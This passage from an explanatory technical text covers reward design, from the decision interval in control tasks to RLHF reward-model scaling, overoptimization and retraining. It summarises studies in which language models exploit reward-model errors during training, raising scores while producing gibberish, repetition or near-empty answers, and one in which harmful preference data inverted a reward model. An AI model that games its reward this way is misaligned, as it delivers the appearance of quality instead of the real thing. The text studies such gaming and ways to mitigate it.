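| Catch after 10 seconds | +9 | 0 |
| No catch in 20 seconds | −2 | −20 |
| Success rate at which chasing beats crashing | above 7% | above 85% |

A wolf that catches a sheep in half its chases should hunt if it makes one decision per second but crash into a rock if it makes ten, even though its speed, the sheep and the rocks are the same. More training would not help, because crashing earns more reward on average than hunting when the wolf makes ten decisions per second.

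The same mistake would make a car less careful. At the intersection in the previous section, the car lost 0.01 points per 0.2-second step, and driving became worthwhile once it averaged 110 metres between collisions. If the car decided every 0.1 seconds and still lost 0.01 points each time, staying put would return −2 instead of −1, and driving would become worthwhile at 73 metres between collisions.

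### Making rewards independent of the interval

To correct this, the designer has to define both rewards and discounting in real time. Let Δ be the number of seconds between decisions, ρ the reward per second, and γ the discount factor for one second. There are 1/Δ decisions per second, so each should bring a reward of ρΔ. A reward t seconds away is t/Δ steps away, and its discount should be γ^t whatever the interval. If g is the discount factor per step, then

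g^(t/Δ) = γ^t, which gives g = γ^Δ.

Over T seconds, the return from a steady reward is then

ρΔ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ^Δ).

For an endless reward of 1 per second and γ = 0.99 per second, the discounted total is 100 at one decision per second and 99.5 at ten. The totals differ slightly because the formula treats each step's reward as if it all arrived at the start of the step. *About Time* (2025) removes this difference by discounting continuously within the step. With γ = 0.9 per unit of time, a penalty of 1 per unit of time then comes to 0.0995 over a tenth of a unit, instead of 0.1.

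Only rewards that build up over time should be multiplied by Δ. The wolf's catch is a single event, so its reward should stay at 10 points. If the designer multiplied that reward by 0.1 as well, a wolf that made a catch after 10 seconds would gain 1 point for it and lose 1 point in time penalties.

Leaving γ unchanged when the agent acts more often makes it short-sighted. With γ at 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its value in 69 seconds if the agent makes one decision per second, and in 7 seconds if it makes ten. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) prevents this by setting γ to 1 − Δ/T, where Δ is the time between decisions and T is the chosen horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent should look in physical time. With 10 time units between decisions and a horizon of 100, γ is 0.9. When the interval is short compared with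 the horizon, this rule gives almost the same result as γ^Δ.

A designer can check the correction without training an agent by computing the return of one recorded episode at both intervals. If the two returns differ substantially, changing the interval has changed the task.

### Why very short intervals still hurt learning

Short intervals are hard to learn from even when rewards and discounting are correct. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that as the interval shrinks, the values of all actions in a state approach the value of the state itself. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second has almost no effect on the total reward if the agent acts well afterwards.

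For example, suppose a state is worth 100 and a wrong action loses 1 point per second while it lasts. With one decision per second, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99. With a hundred decisions per second, the two actions are worth 100 and 99.99. An estimation error of 0.1 is too small to change which action looks better in the first case, but can easily do so in the second.

Their method, Deep Advantage Updating, learns two separate quantities: the value V of the state, and the advantage A of each action per unit of time. The value of an action is then

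Q = V + Δ × A.

In the example, A is 0 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one at every interval, so the network can distinguish the two. The method keeps the best action's advantage at 0 by subtracting the network's output for that action from the others. It also makes the learning rate proportional to Δ, because an agent that makes ten times as many updates per second should make each one a tenth as large. Tallec and colleagues prove that if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than Δ, the weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time.

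Exploration also needs adjusting when an agent acts more often. Many agents explore by occasionally choosing a random action. A robot that moves left or right at random at 1 metre per second typically ends up about 30 centimetres from where it started after a second if it chooses a direction ten times, but only 3 centimetres if it chooses a thousand times, because more of its movement cancels out. Tallec and colleagues therefore use random noise that persists from one step to the next.

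The experiments compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG on simulated robots, averaging over five runs. On Ant and HalfCheetah, DDPG got worse as the interval between actions shrank from 0.05 to 0.002 seconds. On a pendulum, DDPG's results became more erratic. Deep Advantage Updating coped well with shorter intervals on Ant, the pendulum and a two-legged walker, but not clearly on HalfCheetah. The comparison with DQN, on a fifth task of balancing a pole on a cart, was too noisy to interpret.

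In these comparisons, DDPG and DQN already used the corrected discount factor. Also scaling their rewards and learning rates made the results slightly worse, so the correction from the previous subsection cannot replace a better learning method. Tallec and colleagues' own set-up also still depended somewhat on the interval. Its replay buffer held a million steps, which is about 14 hours of experience at 0.05 seconds per step but only 33 minutes at 0.002 seconds.

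Theoretical guarantees also get weaker as the agent makes more decisions per episode. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives the example of a bound on the reward lost while learning, whose main term grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions per episode. Halving the interval between decisions would multiply that term by 16 for an episode of the same length. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss need not grow 16-fold. The paper looks for conditions under which a guarantee can avoid this growth.

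### Repeating each action

Designers often lengthen the decision interval by having the agent repeat each action for several frames. Hessel and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for this: the values of different actions lie further apart, which makes the actions easier to rank; the agent needs less computation; and it explores more widely because it spends less time jittering back and forth.

The best number of times to repeat each action can be hard to guess. In one test, an agent moved around a cycle of 11 states, where one action took it forward and the other kept it in place. It got 100 points for choosing to stay in the last state, ten moves from the start, and nothing otherwise. If it repeated every action twice, it could reach that state in five decisions. With three repeats it jumped over the last state on the first lap and needed seven decisions, and with ten repeats it needed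 only one. Performance depended strongly on the number of repeats, but an agent that could choose how many times to repeat each action quickly learned a suitable number.

On the 57 Atari games, Hessel and colleagues compared agents that repeated each action the usual four times, a learned number of times up to six, or not at all. The learned number did almost as well as four. Agents without repeats kept up for the first 100 million frames but then stopped improving sooner, which Hessel and colleagues think may be due to poorer exploration. These agents also learned their own discount factors. A fixed discount factor would have made the comparison less fair, because γ = 0.99 per four-frame decision corresponds to 0.9975 per frame. An agent that dropped the repeats and kept 0.99 would look only a quarter as far ahead.

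Unlike a change to the replay ratio, action repeat limits what the agent can do. If a game requires a reaction within two frames, an agent that repeats each action for four frames cannot play it perfectly, however well it learns. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) reduced the number of decisions in control tasks from 31 to 8 per second. Its own controller kept most of its performance, but the alternatives lost considerably more. Fewer decisions make it easier to work out which one caused a result, but each mistake lasts longer.

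Letting the agent choose how long to hold each action avoids a fixed compromise on how often it acts. *TARC* (2025) does this for robots, with a limit on how many decisions they may make. Training turns the limit into a penalty for each decision. This kind of penalty was a mistake for the wolf, but here it gives the robot a reason to hold an action until a new decision is worth making.

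## Language models trained on a score without a ceiling

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer as a designer can for metres driven or sheep caught. Developers of language models therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network learns from people's judgements to score answers, and its score serves as the reward. This score replaces hand-chosen weights. The network's training determines the score's scale and zero point and sets no upper limit.

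### How a reward model gets its scale

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages of training. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. In one comparison, the prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. The annotator preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over the answer "Jacob Zuma".

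The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r_A and r_B are the two scores. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

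As with the comparisons of short segments described earlier, only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 6 is meaningless without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The gap between the two scores has no upper limit. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which multiplies several thousand features of the prompt and answer by weights and adds up the results. Doubling these weights doubles every score, and so every gap. Training also favours large gaps, because the loss for a single recorded choice, −log σ(gap), falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss never reaches 0, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Disagreement among annotators limits the gap. If 88% of them prefer A, the best fit is a gap of 2.

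*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant whose features and weights cannot be negative, so the score has a floor of 0 but no ceiling.

When the raw score is used as a reward, a language model can gain a large reward for a tiny improvement. Suppose it improves an answer until its score lead over a reference answer grows from 5 to 10. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of people who prefer the answer rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%, yet the reward rises by 5. That is five times the increase in reward when the lead grows from 0 to 1, which raises the share from 50% to 73%.

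High scores are also less trustworthy. Duan and colleagues explain that annotations are noisy and inconsistent, and that networks learn shortcuts such as length, phrasing or style. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep raising the score for answers far longer than any people judged.

### Multiplying the score by minus one

Multiplying all rewards by a negative constant reverses their order. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper from OpenAI, reports that a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The team was training a model to write text with positive sentiment, but the bug rewarded negative sentiment instead.

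The text was still fluent, because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This sounds as if it should have made matters worse. The likely explanation is that training maximises a single total,

score − β × (log of the probability ratio),

where the ratio compares the trained model's probability for the answer with the reference model's. Flipping the sign of the whole total would reward the model for low scores and also for drifting away from natural language, which would produce gibberish. If the penalty inside the total has the wrong sign too, its two minus signs cancel. What remains is

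−score − β × (log of the probability ratio),

which rewards low scores but still penalises drift.

With the flipped score, the 7-to-1 odds in the first section's example would favour the worse answer. The paper describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A KL penalty keeps a model's text close to ordinary language, which includes many bad answers.

Bad training data can have a similar effect without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain, which inverted its preferences in seven others. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of preferences moved the model's internal features for sound and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful data then rotated the features of harmful answers to the side that the last layer scores positively.

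### Bounding the score during training

A score without a ceiling can ruin a model even when the score has the right sign and the data are reasonable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, and it agreed with the recorded choice in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy and trains a value network, the critic, to predict the return.

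The first experiments put a ceiling on the plain score, for example by replacing any score above 5 with 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced the average score but raised the win rate, or how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the new answers to those from before reinforcement learning. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

They then replaced the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

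where r_ref is the score of an answer that the model gave to the same prompt before reinforcement learning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one, so they call the method Preference As Reward (PAR). The reward starts near 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. By default, PAR averages over ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well.

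Leaving out the reference answer made the results much worse. If typical scores for a prompt are around 4, an improvement from 4 to 5 raises σ(r) only from 0.982 to 0.993. With the reference score subtracted, the same improvement raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.73, an increase about twenty times as large. The sigmoid needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons between answers cannot provide.

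The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts. The best checkpoint is the model version saved during that epoch with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Reward used in training | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50% | 50% |
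| Plain score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of running mean | 0% | 70.6% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Reward model with weights averaged over five versions | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max (running minimum becomes 0, maximum becomes 1) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

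After one epoch on the plain score, the model almost never won a comparison. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". But the same training run had earlier produced a model that won about 70% of its comparisons, as good as anything PAR achieved. (PAR's final model scored slightly above its best checkpoint because Fu and colleagues chose the checkpoint on different prompts, so gaps of a point or two mean little.)

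PAR therefore gave the developer a longer period in which to stop training without losing much, but it did not raise the peak, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The longer period is useful because the reward model's score keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse, so a developer without an independent judge wouldn't know when to stop. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs, the min-max and averaged-model versions deteriorated while PAR held up. They expect any method to fail if training continues long enough.

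The final gap between PAR and min-max was 3.8 points in the table and 4.4 without the length correction, both slightly less than the "at least 5" in the paper's abstract.

The two methods based on a running mean failed even though both keep rewards to a moderate size, probably because their limits rise with the model's scores, while a fixed reference answer stays the same. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, clipping caps them at 3. Once the model has learned to score around 6, the cap is about 7, so higher scores bring more reward again.

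The logarithm of the sigmoid has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. Its reference point was the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it levels off at higher scores than PAR does. The shape of the curve also mattered, since a sigmoid shifted to rise slowly at first and then flatten abruptly gave lower win rates early on and did not prevent exploitation later.

### Unstable learning or a wrong score

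Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards destabilise the critic. If returns vary widely, the critic predicts them badly, and its errors lead to overly large changes in the policy. The critic's loss was steadier with PAR. Fu and colleagues also prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². However, their PPO runs used γ = 1, for which the formula gives no limit. PAR still keeps the variation in the final score small at γ = 1, but the theorem doesn't show that this prevented the collapse.

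The results point at least as much to errors in the reward model as to an unreliable critic. Dividing scores by their standard deviation gives the critic rewards of ordinary size, but the win rate still fell to 0.03%. In those runs the score went up while the answers got worse, which is reward exploitation by the check in the first section. If an unreliable critic had only kept the model from learning, the score should have been worse too.

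With the plain score and three of the shaped versions, win rates started to fall when the average score reached about 6. Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted preferences with the judge's choices. Under all the methods that reshape the score without changing the reward model, the two agreed at first but diverged once the predicted preference passed 80%, which corresponds to a score only about 1.4 above the reference answer's.

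PAR helps here because very high scores earn little extra reward. Suppose a good answer scores 5 points above the reference and a nonsensical one, through an error in the reward model, scores 10 above it. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main experiments. With the plain score, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the nonsense by e^(5/0.005), or e^1000. With PAR, the two rewards differ by only 0.0066, which multiplies the odds by about 3.8. If the nonsense is a million times less likely than the good answer under the reference model, it stays rare with PAR.

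Fu and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic and instead compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, here in groups of five. They found no reward hacking, which they cite as further support for their explanation. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the score.

This result fits the critic explanation but doesn't establish it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so in a group of five no answer can have a normalized score above 2. Removing the critic therefore also introduced a bound. The raw scores also fell instead of climbing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trained without a critic reaches the region where the reward model is wrong.

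### Capping scores while a model writes

Exploitation can occur without a critic or any training of the language model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, studied a method that steers an already trained model as it generates text. For each of the most likely next tokens, the method adds the token's log-probability to 1/β times the reward model's score for the text so far, then picks the token with the highest total.

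They used this method with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 1,000 prompts and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the answers with unsteered ones. At 1/β = 0.5, they saw no exploitation. As they raised 1/β towards 2, the scores kept rising, but the steered model's share of wins and ties dropped below 40%. Capping scores at 5 lowered the average score and raised this share at the higher strengths. With a cap of 2, they saw no exploitation at any strength they tested.

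A wrong score is therefore enough to cause exploitation. But the errors may be larger here than in Fu and colleagues' training runs, because the method scores unfinished answers, while reward models learn from complete ones.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a bound on the reward limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which has a penalty of 0. The optimal policy's penalty, β times the KL divergence, therefore can't be larger than the reward it gains over the reference model. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, that gain is at most B, so the divergence is at most B/β.

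For B = 2 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4. For PAR, with B = 1 and β = 0.005, it is 200, which is too loose to offer much protection, so PAR's benefit must come mainly from the flat top of its curve.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

If a developer leaves the score unbounded, raising β is not guaranteed to stop the exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the score into the true quality of the answer and an error, and shows that for some kinds of error there is no guarantee however strong the penalty. Whether there is one depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the reference model's answers.

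A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If a trained model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average score rises by at least about 10 (1% of 1,000). Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.08, because its behavior has changed in only 1% of cases.

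The same gain brings an even smaller penalty when the threshold is higher. The table compares this error with a light-tailed one that exceeds x with probability e^(−x). In each row, the model gives just enough answers above the threshold to raise its average score by about 10.

| Error above | Share of such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
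| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for a gain of 10 shrinks towards 0, so no β is large enough to make the penalty outweigh the gain. With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10, so any β above about 1 is enough.

In the last row, 99,999 of 100,000 answers are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed even though the score has gone up enormously. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for choosing at random among answers that score above a high threshold, so the problem can also occur without a KL penalty.

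They also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches 0. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. For instance, an error that favours long answers is not independent of quality if length affects quality.

To see which case applies, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 answers written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed, although one was ambiguous.

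They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the chat model. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average score, so this exploit would not be worthwhile. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and future reward models may differ.

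Training might also fail to find such exploits where they exist. In the example, an answer with an error above a million would appear once in a trillion attempts, so a model that learns from its own answers would probably never produce one. Kwa and colleagues note that their exploits are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

A collapse does not require heavy-tailed errors either. With β = 0.005, as in Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the penalty can be too weak to outweigh the reward gained by exploiting a light-tailed error.

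A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average by at most 0.01, however large the error in the underlying score.

### A bonus that needed two bounds

A bound on the reward doesn't help if the reward is still rising when the answers turn bad. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), for example, Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. When the reward depended only on these checks, the models neglected the request itself. Across five model settings, the average share of constraints satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while a language-model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

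To restore quality, they first added a bonus for answers that the model would have found likely before training, given the request without its constraints. The bonus was

0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token),

so it could never exceed 0.1. This ceiling did not prevent exploitation, because the bonus reaches it only when every token is perfectly predictable. Repetitive text comes closest. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and repeated themselves heavily.

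The final method, CALIF, rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a set range. Before training, the model answers each request once with its constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both computed from the request alone, usually form a lower and an upper bound. An answer between the bounds gets the reward for the check plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer below the lower bound gets only the reward for the check, and one above the upper bound gets nothing.

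| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, very short answers that satisfied the constraints but contained little information could receive the bonus. Without the upper bound, answers became longer and more predictable, and quality fell below its starting level. Only the version with both bounds improved on the original model in both respects.

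Replacing the bonus with a stronger KL penalty worked less well. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 returned quality to 3.98, but the model satisfied only 23.0% of the constraints, barely more than before training. CALIF also lost much of the gain from rewarding the check alone, though some of that gain came from answers that ignored the request.

### What a cap costs

A cap removes distinctions between good answers. Suppose three answers score 4, 6 and 8 points above the reference. With a cap at 5, the second and third get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the better one. The sigmoid preserves the order by giving them rewards of 0.982, 0.9975 and 0.9997, but the top two differ by only 0.002, which noise in training can easily hide.

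Wang and colleagues measured this drawback with a second steering method, in which a network predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. The average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with steering, and 2.96 with steering on capped scores, so the cap removed nearly all of the gain. With the token-by-token method described earlier, the cap did not lower the average, which was 3.26 without it and 3.29 with it. All these averages are uncapped scores from the same reward model that steered the answers, so they show a loss in quality only as far as those scores can be trusted.

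How much useful information a cap discards therefore depends on how well the reward model ranks good answers. Fu and colleagues' reward model became unreliable at a lead of about 1.4, so flattening the rewards beyond that point discarded little. With a more accurate reward model, a cap would discard more.

Where the bound is placed also matters. Wang and colleagues asked which reward between 0 and B gives the user the best answers on average when the KL penalty is fixed and the original score is correct. The optimal reward gives B to every answer above a quality threshold and 0 to every answer below it, ignoring all other differences in quality. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average quality of the steered model's answers under this reward.

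They illustrate the benefit with a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards are also 1 and 2 and β = 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%.

A hard threshold is fragile because a small error in the score can move an answer from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore use a sigmoid centred on the threshold. In the test where the plain cap had reduced the average score to 2.96, this version raised it to 3.37. The min-max rule reached 3.09 in the same test. Under that rule, a single extreme score squeezes all the others together. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but if a fourth answer scores 21, the first three become 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

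## How often a learned reward model is retrained

A ceiling on the score limits how much a policy can gain from an error in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the error. Developers can try to correct it by collecting judgements of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. The reward-model refresh interval determines how long the policy can exploit an error before this retraining.

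A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data, but as the policy trains, its outputs become less like that data. Training also favours answers that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average can then be expected to be only 2 points better than average, with the other 2 points due to error. Underrated answers are rarely discovered, because the policy stops producing them.

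### Feedback that stopped too early

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a reward predictor learned from their choices. The agents trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare clips of the agents' latest play.

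To test whether continuing feedback mattered, the researchers also trained predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In these tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of people, usually 5,500 per Atari game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

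Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. This is plausible in Pong, where a beginner loses nearly every point, so early clips show many lost points and few won ones. Once the agent could return every ball, its play resembled few of the clips used to train the predictor.

In their main experiments, they requested comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so an agent gets as many comparisons between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. The predictor is then reasonably good from the start but can still adapt later. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations to the method and still reported some reward hacking, despite continuing feedback.

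Reward learning is offline if developers collect the comparisons once, from fixed policies. In online learning, the policy keeps producing new outputs for comparison, and the reward model keeps learning from them. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations were still offline.

### True reward rises, then falls

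In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a fixed reward model before its answers get worse. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and treated the gold score as the true quality.

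They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to 0 at the start, followed two curves:

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd).

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, still held when tested up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

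Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For reinforcement learning it lies at

d\* = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd\*.

The gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.5, at a KL divergence of 55. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.18, raises the peak to 1.9 and moves it to a divergence of 106, so a policy can be optimised much further against a slightly more robust reward model before the gold score starts to fall.

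Larger proxies had a lower β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score, but training four times on the same data did not. Policy size mattered little, though only two sizes were tested. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

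*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always choose a larger reward model, since they usually build it from an existing pretrained model. Training directly on preferences without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits those methods.

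Collecting more comparisons before training starts brings slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K can improve the average answer by at most roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log M)),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts.) Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises this limit only from 4.3σ to 4.8σ. Increasing K beyond log M doesn't raise it at all and adds a risk of overoptimisation.

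Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew as √(log M), though for the smallest proxy log M fit almost as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, log M is not a suitable budget for a PPO run.

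### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose that the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining adds βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds, k, adds βd log 2. According to the paper, this can't continue for arbitrarily many rounds, and the assumptions need testing. Retraining doesn't reduce the errors reflected in α, such as random noise in the scores.

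Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, carried out four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings had eight runs. The researchers varied three choices:

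| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best, and sampling slightly beat the latest round |
| Reward model | Latest one, average or lowest score of all of them, or one with averaged weights | Combining small reward models brought little over using the latest |
| Start of each policy | Original model, last policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

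In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences with all three ways of choosing comparisons, if the policy restarted from the original model.

In the version that used only the latest comparisons, the reward model had no more data than in the first round and the policy started from the same place, so the improvement must have come from comparing more relevant answers. Pooling the rounds gave the fourth reward model four times as much data, which probably explains much of pooling's advantage. Sampling from all the rounds without increasing the total number of comparisons helped only slightly, so leaving out the earlier rounds seems to have done less harm than having little data.

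Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which leaves less room for further learning. Blending the previous policy with its own starting point steadily improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, blending worked substantially better, and combining reward models worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

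For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains, in the proportions 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 for the second, third and fourth rounds. But it assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas the best method here restarted from the original model each round.

### The case against constant retraining

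Frequent retraining needs a steady supply of judgements. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Long answers take more time to judge than two-second clips. If a developer can afford 4,000 comparisons, spreading them over forty rounds would give only 100 new ones per round, too few to train a reward model without the older data. Pooling old and new comparisons means more training in each later round, so four rounds train on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches of comparisons instead of 4.

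However, online learning may reduce the total number of preference labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Their method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to explore, so faster updates explain only part of the difference. They extrapolate a thousandfold reduction at 1 million labels.

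Each retraining also changes the objective, sometimes in ways unrelated to quality. Since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, a new reward model might score every answer 3 points higher than the old one. A value network would then underestimate every answer until it adjusted. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by normalising the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also chose learning algorithms that work well when rewards change, and increased exploration on the robot tasks where necessary.

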